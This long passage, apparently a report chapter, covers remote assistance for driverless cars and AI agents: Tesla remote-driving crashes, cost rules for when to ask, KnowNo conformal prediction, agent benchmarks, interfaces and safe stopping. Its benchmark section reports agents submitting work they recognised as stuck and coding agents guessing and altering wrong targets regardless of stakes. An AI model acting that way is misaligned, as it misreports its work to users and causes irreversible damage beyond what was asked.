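The tool has features of both kinds of help. The employee does not turn a wheel, and "move forward a little" is a very coarse instruction. But the employee also decides when the car moves, and the fixed steering angles seem to leave the car little control over where it goes. Tesla's nudge is similar, and Tesla lists it with the ordinary commands rather than with direct control. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* argues that the task determines the category, rather than the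 supervisor's equipment. By that test, the tool is a form of high-level rescue if the car watches for people standing on the shoulder and can refuse to move. If the employee has to watch for them, it is closer to remote driving at a very low speed. Waymo's letter does not make clear which description fits the tool.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential, then released 17 of them in May 2026. Electrek concluded in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that the automated system was not at fault in most cases. In two of the 17, however, a remote supervisor had been driving, and three more crashes with a remote supervisor driving have since appeared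 in the data.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not proceed. The supervisor took over, turned left, and drove up a curb into a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The supervisor took over to help with navigation and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site. | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The supervisor was getting the car out of a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope. | 2 mph |
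| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The supervisor moved it forward into the SUV. | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The supervisor was driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. | about 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two cars each had a safety monitor on board but no passengers when they crashed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports minor damage and no injuries in Houston. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reports that both August crashes caused only property damage and that neither car had passengers.

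Delay alone does not explain the last three crashes well, and a poor view seems at least as likely a cause. At 0.4 mph a car moves only about 9 centimeters in half a second, though even that may be too much in a gap between a truck and an SUV. A supervisor who relies on cameras may not see a stump in the grass, and may find it hard to judge the last few centimeters beside a parked car. Tesla's speed limits make such a collision mild but do not improve the supervisor's view. Some of these places would also have been awkward for a driver in the car.

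Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is true of any set of crash reports, since a takeover that goes well does not produce a crash report. Calculating a crash rate requires the total number of takeovers, which Tesla does not publish. Five crashes would be a rate of 10 percent in 50 takeovers, but 0.1 percent in 5,000. Even a known rate would need careful interpretation, because supervisors take over mainly in places the car has already failed to handle on its own.

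The count of five may also be incomplete. NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of automation that the company reports as engaged. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a Tesla critic's analysis of NHTSA's data, notes that Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. In two of them, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the field provided, so only the written description shows who was driving. NHTSA's totals therefore do not separate these crashes from those that the software caused. Motorhead still counted five in late November 2026, out of 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025.

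Motorhead also found no remote driver at the controls in any of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is unsurprising, since neither company drives its cars remotely, and it does not show that advice is harmless. Bad advice is harder to identify as the cause of a crash than bad steering, because when a car follows a supervisor's suggested path into a fence, the car was driving, and a short report may not mention the advice.

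### The case for direct control

High-level rescue requires a car that can act on the supervisor's answer, and some stuck cars cannot find a way through even when they see the scene correctly. Brecht and colleagues identify three situations that favor steering: the scene keeps changing, the car has to negotiate with other road users, or the way out is so long or so hard to see that it would take many instructions. A supervisor who is steering can creep forward, see how another driver reacts, and stop again. With waypoints, each of those steps may need a new instruction.

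Direct control also matters when the car has to move soon. A taxi stopped across a fire station's exit does harm for as long as it stays there, even though the car itself is in a safe state. Someone on the scene can often drive an ordinary car away, but this is becoming less dependable. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If a Cybercab's software can't find a way out, a police officer can't just get in and drive it. The remaining options are remote driving, a visit from someone with suitable equipment, or a tow truck.

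Some companies regard remote driving as a normal part of their service. Waymo writes in its letter that other US and Chinese companies use it, but Waymo is a competitor and does not name them. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* cites consultancy reports of growing demand for remote driving in consumer vehicles. Remote driving also works for cars that cannot drive themselves, for which high-level rescue is not an option.

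Even supporters of direct control have reason to limit it to low speeds. *Introducing ROADS* cites a 2021 report by Cummings and colleagues, who considered it unsafe to make a remote person take over a fast-moving car within seconds. They did not rule out takeovers below 10 mph or after the car had pulled over. Tesla's limits fall within this range.

### A rule of choice

The decision depends on three things: how likely the agent is to free itself with advice, what it costs to leave the agent stuck, and how dangerous delay makes direct control. One way to combine them is to ask what happens if advice fails. The supervisor then needs a fallback, either driving the car remotely or sending someone to fetch it. It is worth trying high-level rescue first if

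p × F > c × t

where p is the chance that advice works, F is the cost of the cheaper fallback, c is the cost of each minute the car stays stuck, and t is the number of minutes the attempt takes. The left side is what the attempt can be expected to save, and the right side is what it costs.

The figures in this example are illustrative. An attempt at advice takes 1 minute. Remote driving takes 2 minutes and adds a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 crash, which costs $100 on average. Sending someone takes 30 minutes and costs $50. A car in a parking lot loses 50 cents a minute in fares, while one blocking a busy lane costs everyone a total of $20 a minute.

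| | Parking lot | Busy lane |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of driving the car remotely | $101 | $140 |
| Cost of sending someone | $65 | $650 |
| Cheaper fallback | Send someone | Drive remotely |
| Try advice first if its chance of working is above | 0.8% | 14% |

In the parking lot, advice is worth trying if it has almost any chance of working, and if the advice fails, the car can wait for a visit. In the busy lane, the supervisor should still try advice first unless the car seems quite helpless, but if the advice fails, the supervisor should drive the car directly.

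Delay affects this calculation by raising the risk of a crash. If a slow or unsteady connection raised that risk from 1 percent to 10 percent, the expected cost of remote driving in the busy lane would rise from $140 to $1,040, and it would be better to send someone even there. Driving more slowly reduces the risk but adds minutes. The crash cost also has to include possible injuries, so the case against remote driving would be stronger next to a crowded sidewalk.

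However much harm each minute of waiting does, advice that takes 1 minute and has a better than even chance of working is still the right first attempt. Remote driving takes 2 minutes in this example, and the car is still in the way during that time. The exception is when the harm jumps instead of rising steadily. If a car has stopped on a railroad crossing and a train is due in two minutes, there may be time for only one attempt, and the supervisor should choose whichever is more likely to clear the track.

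## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

A stuck car should usually try asking for advice first. Often, though, an agent could continue alone and has to decide whether its best guess is good enough. A car that never asks will eventually drive into a closed lane, but stopping for advice at every odd cone holds up traffic and overwhelms the supervisors. A coding assistant faces the same choice when it is told to delete "the old branch" and that could mean any of three branches.

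### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent can either act on its own choice now or ask the supervisor first. If p is the chance that its choice is wrong and L is the loss from a wrong choice, acting alone costs pL on average. Asking doesn't remove the whole risk, because supervisors also make mistakes. With a supervisor's error rate of e, an average loss of eL remains. Asking also takes some of the supervisor's attention, which costs c, and makes the agent wait for the expected response time W, which costs h per second. The total cost of asking is therefore eL + c + hW, and asking is better than acting alone when

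(p − e)L > c + hW

For example, a car might have a 3 percent chance of being wrong about which lane the cones close, while a supervisor would be wrong 0.5 percent of the time. A wrong choice costs $10,000, the supervisor's attention costs $2, and each second of waiting in traffic costs 50 cents. Asking the supervisor reduces expected losses from wrong choices by 0.025 × $10,000, or $250.

| Expected response time | Cost of attention and waiting | Saving from the answer | Better choice |
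|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $7 | $250 | Ask |
| 600 seconds | $302 | $250 | Act alone |

The two choices cost the same at a response time of 496 seconds, a little over 8 minutes.

The same inequality gives the probability of error above which the car should ask. This threshold is 0.57 percent with a 10-second response and 3.52 percent with a 600-second response. If the worst outcome were a scraped wheel costing $100, the threshold would be 7.5 percent even with a 10-second response. A car programmed to ask whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level will therefore ask too often in some situations and too rarely in others.

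The rule assumes that the agent has the correct value of p for the current case, that it follows the answer it gets, and that a supervisor's mistake does as much harm as its own. It also assumes that every second of waiting does equal harm, so only the average response time matters. If a train is due in two minutes, however, the designer needs to know how often an answer takes longer than that. The scene must also stay the same during the wait, and one request must not delay another, although in practice each request lengthens the queue for every other agent. Finally, the rule gives the agent only two options. If the expected wait is 10 minutes, a car might do better to turn around than to ask or drive on.

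Averages are also a poor guide when a single mistake cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) analyzes an agent that tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of its chances at each step. The aim is for the agent to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

Waiting for an answer can also barely interrupt the agent's work. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its cars request help in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and they keep making their own decisions until the answer arrives. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. The rule's h is then close to zero, so even a slight doubt can justify a request. A request still takes up a person's attention if they have begun to study the scene by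 the time the car withdraws it.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar rule on language-model agents, though without a penalty for waiting. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely replies, estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive value. The rule was compared with several simpler methods, including a confidence threshold tuned by hand for each task, and did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One task mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, so an agent that considered only its confidence would have ignored the difference in stakes.

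### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

The main weakness of any such rule is that p may be inaccurate. A language model may give actions a 95 percent chance of being right when far more than 5 percent of them are wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a study of agents that are penalized for each piece of information they request, also found that good decisions depend on well-calibrated probabilities.

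*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. KnowNo does not need a trustworthy p because it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here." The model then chooses among them as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability it gives to each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option.

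Before the robot starts work, its designers collect scenarios like those it will encounter and label the correct step in each. The score of a scenario is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step, so a high score means that the model was far off. The designers sort the N scores from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable error rate ε. The threshold is the score at position k, where

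k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 400 scenarios and an error target of 15 percent, the threshold is the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which is rounded up. If that score is 0.90, the robot keeps every step to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.10. If the plastic bowl gets 0.60, the metal bowl 0.25 and every other option less than 0.10, two steps remain and the robot asks which one to take. If the plastic bowl gets 0.93, only one step remains and the robot goes ahead.

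The method works because the score of a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 401 scores. The chance that it falls in the first 341 places is 341/401, or 85.04 percent, and when it does, the set contains the correct step. This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, though a worse model produces larger sets and more questions.

That 85 percent is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios the designers might have collected, so the set they did collect could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, chosen so that at least 99 percent of possible calibration sets would meet the target. By their formula, the threshold rises from the 341st smallest score to about the 357th, so the robot asks more often.

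In simulation, a robot arm rearranged colored blocks and bowls according to ambiguous instructions, such as moving "a few" blocks or putting a block "next to" a bowl. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials per method for each kind of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85 percent. Their method, KnowNo, stayed closest to the target overall. Methods that prompted the model to say whether it was certain did not let the user set the error rate.

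The researchers also tested KnowNo on physical robots. One robot sorted toy food using partial information about a person's tastes, and another worked in an office kitchen. The comparison method used the same confidence scores without conformal calibration, and the researchers adjusted it to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
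|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, uncalibrated scores | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated scores | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced the number of questions somewhat, but these robots still needed a person in most trials, partly because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and partly because of the limits of the 2023 language model. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the kitchen robot would have had to ask for help in 86 percent of cases to reach the same target.

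In the kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of a step and not the robot's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the person always answers correctly. If the robot's camera misses the metal bowl, the robot will not ask about it.

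The guarantee is also an average over scenarios. If 90 percent of a robot's work is routine and fails 10 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent is unusual and fails 60 percent of the time, the overall failure rate is 15 percent. The robot would meet a 15 percent target while failing in most of the unusual cases. Unless designers set a separate target for dangerous actions, the same error rate applies to putting a metal bowl in the microwave as to misplacing a block.

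The most serious limit is that the new scenarios must be of the same kind as the calibration scenarios. If the robot moves to a house where the family calls its soup pot "the bowl," the model may confidently choose the wrong object. Scores then exceed the threshold more often than they did in calibration, and the argument about 401 equally likely places no longer holds. If 30 percent of the scores in the new house exceed the threshold, the correct step will be missing from the set 30 percent of the time. The robot may not ask for help more often, because a confidently wrong model still produces a set with one step in it. A designer would have to detect the shift another way, such as by checking a random sample of the robot's unassisted decisions, and then recalibrate.

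### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

KnowNo chooses among a handful of steps and needs several hundred labeled examples. Coding assistants and other software agents work on long tasks where nobody can list the options in advance. Whether they ask usually depends on the model's own judgment, which several groups tested in 2026.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into most of the 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Each gap was a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements. Agents could call a simulated person, who supplied the missing information if a question addressed a gap and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, both with all the information and when it had to ask, and the share of gaps it asked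 about.

| Model | Database: told everything | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps asked about | Software: told everything | Software: had to ask | Software: gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

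The drop is steep partly because the tasks were designed so that an agent had to close every gap to pass. An agent with a 60 percent chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 13 percent of attempts. But the models also asked about few of the gaps, particularly in software tasks.

When OpenAI's models failed, they had mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude more often noticed a problem but didn't resolve it. In 45 percent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under alignment, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Only 26 percent of its questions in software tasks addressed a real gap, compared with 54 percent in database tasks. An agent therefore needs to turn its uncertainty into a specific question as well as detect it.

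Both abilities seem to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question that addressed a gap, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps covered. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that another trained agent asked a question on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases, including clear ones.

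The rule for asking also implies that an agent should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. The agents ran with approval prompts turned off but could still stop and ask.

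Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes made almost no difference. Agents went ahead in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would spread. In terms of the rule, they responded somewhat to p and hardly at all to L. Ji and colleagues suggest that the agent can easily see what to ask when the target is unclear, while high stakes signal danger without pointing to a missing fact.

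Agents that guessed often got it wrong. When the instruction fully named the target, 67.9 percent of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When the description of the target was vaguest, only 8.6 percent were, and in 75.1 percent the agent changed the wrong object. How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex and in 10.5 percent in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a separate tool. The models tested were fairly small, and stronger ones may weigh the stakes better, but a designer can easily avoid relying on that by requiring confirmation for irreversible actions.

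### Which question to ask, and how early

An agent may be missing many facts, most of which may not matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents identify the ones that do. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. For each fact, software considered the situation with and without it and found the plan with the best worst-case result. The loss that remained was due to not knowing the fact. If one plan was best either way, the loss was zero and there was no point in asking.

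In one task, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, not 11:40 as the records show, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which sounds equally important but doesn't change the best plan. Even a fact that affects profit may not be worth asking about. In a candy-making task, a correction to the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so the maker loses the money whether or not the agent asks.

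The four models tested were only slightly better at uncovering facts that mattered (39 to 52 percent) than matched facts that did not (32 to 41 percent). Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In the driving task, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride makes a difference only once the agent knows the other facts. A method that looks just one question ahead, like that of Dong and colleagues, may therefore skip a question that would be useful in combination with another.

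How much an answer helps also depends on when the agent receives it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the work. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing part of the goal had a success score of 0.40. Agents that learned it after 10 percent of the work scored 0.78, almost as high as if they had known it from the start. After 30 percent the score was 0.50, and after 70 percent the information no longer helped. Missing input, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly. But agents that received it after 90 percent of the work scored 0.25, lower than the 0.33 of agents that never received it, perhaps because the late correction disrupted work that was nearly done. Some of these groups contained only a few tasks, so the figures are uncertain.

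When Gulati and colleagues let the models decide whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 percent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, too late to help much if the goal was unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) also estimates that clarifying the goal raises success rates by about 15 percentage points, and clarifying the context by about 8.

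Asking everything at the start would not solve this. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Most of the gaps became visible only once it had looked at the data. A sensible order is to settle the goal first, explore the data or the scene, and then ask about the details that remain unclear.

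The person also has to be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions that are relevant to a software task and that the user can probably answer. It matched the results of a GPT-5-level model while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. A remote supervisor can tell a car whether an object is a plastic bag, but probably not how deep a puddle is.

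### The form of the question

A car that is unsure about a row of cones can put its question in at least four ways.

| Form | At the cones | What the supervisor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "How do I get past?" | Works out a solution and explains or draws it | Slow, and the car may misinterpret the answer |
| Yes or no | "Do these cones close my lane?" | Checks one fact | Little help if the real problem is something else |
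| Choice of options | "Go left, go right or wait?" | Compares a few options | The right option may be missing |
| Proposed plan | "I will move into the left lane and pass slowly. Approve?" | Checks the whole plan | Easy to approve without checking |

A more specific question leaves the supervisor less to do but requires the car to have understood more of the situation already. If a police officer is waving traffic onto the shoulder and the car asks whether the cones close its lane, the supervisor can't direct it to the shoulder by answering yes or no. Every closed question therefore needs an option for when none of the other answers fits, such as KnowNo's "an option not listed here."

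Open questions rely on the person to know what the agent needs and to mention it. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of a simulated person's replies. Tests with simulated people can therefore make agents look better at recovering from mistakes than they are. An agent whose plan is rejected should follow up with a specific question, for example about when each vehicle has to be back.

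Waymo describes its system as an exchange of questions and answers. Some questions need only a single fact, such as which lane the cones close, and the supervisor proposes a path only in the most complex situations. According to the company's letter, questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle, and the system sends each one to a person certified for that type of request.

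According to Motional's letter, a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area stops and sends a description of the situation, along with a plan for a person to approve. The company can use the reviewed plans as training data so that its cars need less help later. A plan also shows the supervisor how the car has interpreted the situation. If the car plans to move left and the left lane is closed, the supervisor can see the mistake, which a bare request for permission to proceed would hide. But people who approve many good plans in a row may stop looking closely, a familiar problem with approval prompts in software.

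In *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023) describe software that proposes paths for a supervisor to choose from when a car can't continue within its normal limits. Each path requires the car to relax one or more of those limits, for example by crossing a solid line or driving over a sidewalk, and comes with a list of the limits it relaxes. The software usually offers no more than three paths, so as not to overwhelm the supervisor, and highlights the one with the best balance of distance and preferred surfaces. The supervisor decides whether the exception is justified, and the car remains responsible for driving safely. This division suits their abilities, since the supervisor can judge whether it makes sense to cross the line, while the car can react to a cyclist who appears during the maneuver. Majstorović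 and Diermeyer demonstrated the idea in simulation but did not measure how well supervisors choose.

### An interface built from commands

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a touchscreen on which supervisors help a car mainly through ready-made commands such as "Bypass from Left," "Reroute" and "Progress Slowly." The screen suggests a few commands that fit the reason for the stop and keeps the rest in a second menu. The supervisor can also place points on a map, choose a route the car suggests, or label an object. The design relies on the car usually recognizing why it is stuck. If it doesn't, the suggestions may be useless, and the supervisor has to work out the problem and search the second menu.

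Fourteen experts, most of them experienced operators of unmanned ground vehicles, used a prototype of 175 linked screens to deal with a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic and an obstacle in the road. All but one considered discrete commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a car. One estimated that commands would be enough in 7 out of 10 cases. Four said they would prefer a steering wheel and pedals at the busy intersection, much like the experts in the workshop by Brecht and colleagues.

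The experts had the most trouble with commands whose effect was unclear. Five wanted changes to "Progress Slowly," and one of them asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or creep forward and stop. While "Bypass from Left" delegates a whole maneuver to the car, "Progress Slowly" has an immediate effect and may need repeating, so using it is close to driving the car with buttons. Four experts also resisted a suggested U-turn at the busy intersection because it would not get the car through the traffic. Suggestions like this give the supervisor more to read without solving the problem.

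The prototype averaged 2.78 on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), about the same as the benchmark of 2.82 from earlier studies of other systems. It scored better than the benchmark for usefulness (2.36 against 2.80) but worse for the quality of information (3.46 against 3.02). The study did not compare the interface with another one, and the experts only clicked through still images, so they could not judge the speed of other vehicles. The results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly or accurately people would use such commands in real traffic.

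### What a person called in cold has to see

An on-call supervisor has not watched the drive. In the study by Tener and Lanir, one expert described arriving in the interface "from nowhere" and found it very useful that the screen repeated road signs the car had already passed. A supervisor who sees only the current camera image has to guess at things a driver in the car would know, such as that the lane has been closed for the last 200 meters.

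Waymo's supervisors can rewind the video, which may show whether a truck has been standing there for ten minutes or has only just stopped. The supervisor also needs both the camera images and the car's model of the scene, because a worker who appears only in the images is someone the car has failed to detect. Zoox writes in its letter that its supervisors can see and hear what the car does and see what it intends to do.

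In Tener and Lanir's study, six of the experts also wanted side or rear views in some situations, such as before a U-turn, and five wanted to explore a map. But three warned that supervisors focus so strongly on the video that they may miss a warning at the edge of the screen. The most important information should therefore appear on the video itself, for example as a circle around the object that stopped the car and a line showing how far the car will move if the supervisor approves.

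For the row of cones, a good request might show the last 20 seconds of video with the cones marked and the car's proposed path drawn in. It would state that the path crosses a solid line, that the car cannot determine whether the cones close its lane, and that the car will stay where it is until it gets an answer. It should also show how old the image is, since the scene may have changed. A coding assistant's request could list the three branches that match the instruction, show when each was last changed, and state whether anyone could restore a deleted branch.

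Reading all of this adds to the response time W. With the figures used earlier, 10 more seconds of reading cost $5 in waiting, which is worthwhile if it lowers the supervisor's error rate by more than 0.05 percentage points, for example from 0.5 to 0.44 percent. If a mistake would cost only $100, the same 10 seconds would have to lower the error rate by more than 5 percentage points, which is impossible when the rate is already 0.5 percent, so one picture and a short question are enough for a small decision.

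## What the agent does while it waits

A car that has asked for help at a row of cones has to do something until the answer arrives. The table lists its main options, which it can combine.

| Choice | At the cones | Safe when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | Stop before the first cone | Standing there does little harm | The car blocks other people or runs out of power |
| Retreat | Pull into a side street | The way is clear and the new place is safer | The move itself causes harm |
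| Do other work | Look for another route | The work is useful whatever the answer is | The work rests on a guess about the answer |
| Keep trying | Watch whether other cars get past | New evidence may appear | Repeated checks eventually produce a wrong result |
| Act on a default | Turn around after a minute | The default does little harm if it is wrong | The car mistakes silence for approval |

### When standing still does harm

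Holding still is often the right choice while the agent waits. A coding assistant that pauses before deleting a branch loses only time, and a stationary car cannot run into anything. But a stationary car may block space that other people need.

In March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi near the scene stopped sideways in the road partway through a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo's staff. He took about another 30 seconds to get into the front seat, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said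 the delay had no serious consequences.

The car had stopped halfway through a U-turn, where it could block traffic in both directions. It would not have done so before starting the turn or after finishing it. By the usual measure the car was still safe, because it was standing still and had hit nobody. According to Axios, it got stuck balancing two things it was trying to do at once. One remedy is for the car to check that it has room to finish such a maneuver before starting. If something goes wrong partway, it should try to complete the turn or back out before stopping to wait.

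*Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports a similar case. An empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, and a deputy constable had to drive it away. In both cases, the road stayed blocked until someone used the car's steering wheel to move it.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In one from 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. The collection shows how stopping can go wrong but not how often it does, because nobody files a report when a car stops harmlessly. In a July 8 letter to developers of driverless systems, the US road-safety regulator described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, including cars that blocked ambulances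 (NHTSA, 2026, quoted in Carrier Management, 2026).

Standing still also uses energy. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and the surrounding streets jammed for hours. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Waymo told KQED that many of its cars drove off once the congestion cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that dozens of cars stalled and several of them ran out of battery. Waymo declined to say how many cars ran out of charge.

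Faster answers from supervisors would probably not have helped much that night, because the cars had nowhere to go. But the case shows that a car can hold only for a limited time. Suppose a stationary car has 10 kilowatt-hours left and needs 3 to reach a charger, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 2.5 kilowatts. It can hold for (10 − 3) / 2.5 = 2.8 hours. If the streets around it are filling up, it should leave much sooner, while there is still a way out.

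### Choosing a place to stop

A car that cannot continue its trip has to reach a stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this state is only the least risky one available and is not necessarily safe. For a car whose steering has failed, it may mean stopping in the middle of its lane.

To choose where to wait, the car has to consider the danger of getting to each place, the harm it would do each minute it stands there, how long it is likely to stay, and how hard it will be to leave. The best place therefore depends on the kind of road.

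| Where the trouble starts | Drawback of stopping on the spot | Usually better | What can rule that out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Fast traffic comes up from behind, and drivers do not expect a stationary car | The shoulder, or the next exit if the car can reach it | A bridge without a shoulder, or a failed sensor that makes changing lanes dangerous |
| Intersection | The car blocks several directions at once, including crosswalks | The curb beyond the intersection | A line of cars on the far side, in which case the car may have to back out |
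| Curb | Little, if other people do not need the space | Staying there | A hydrant, a bus stop or the exit of a fire station |

Where a car should stop also depends on why it is stopping. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons, including hardware faults, lost radio connections, fog banks, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the car. In a fog bank, other drivers may see a stationary car too late, so it is better to stop beyond the fog if the car can still drive slowly. A car that has lost its radio connection can usually still drive, and it should avoid stopping in the dead spot, where no answer can reach it. On ice, every further maneuver is a risk, which favors stopping early.

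A car that brakes whenever its connection fails, without checking its surroundings, could stop on a railroad crossing. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a maneuver made without analyzing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk maneuver, even if it ends well. But a car that looks for a better place to stop may still choose badly. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution, and Tandon and colleagues report that some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

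Retreating can also do much worse harm than staying put. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Tandon and colleagues list the case as a stopping incident, but the dragging happened because the car moved again after it had stopped. After any collision, a car should stay where it is until it has established that nobody is underneath or beside it.

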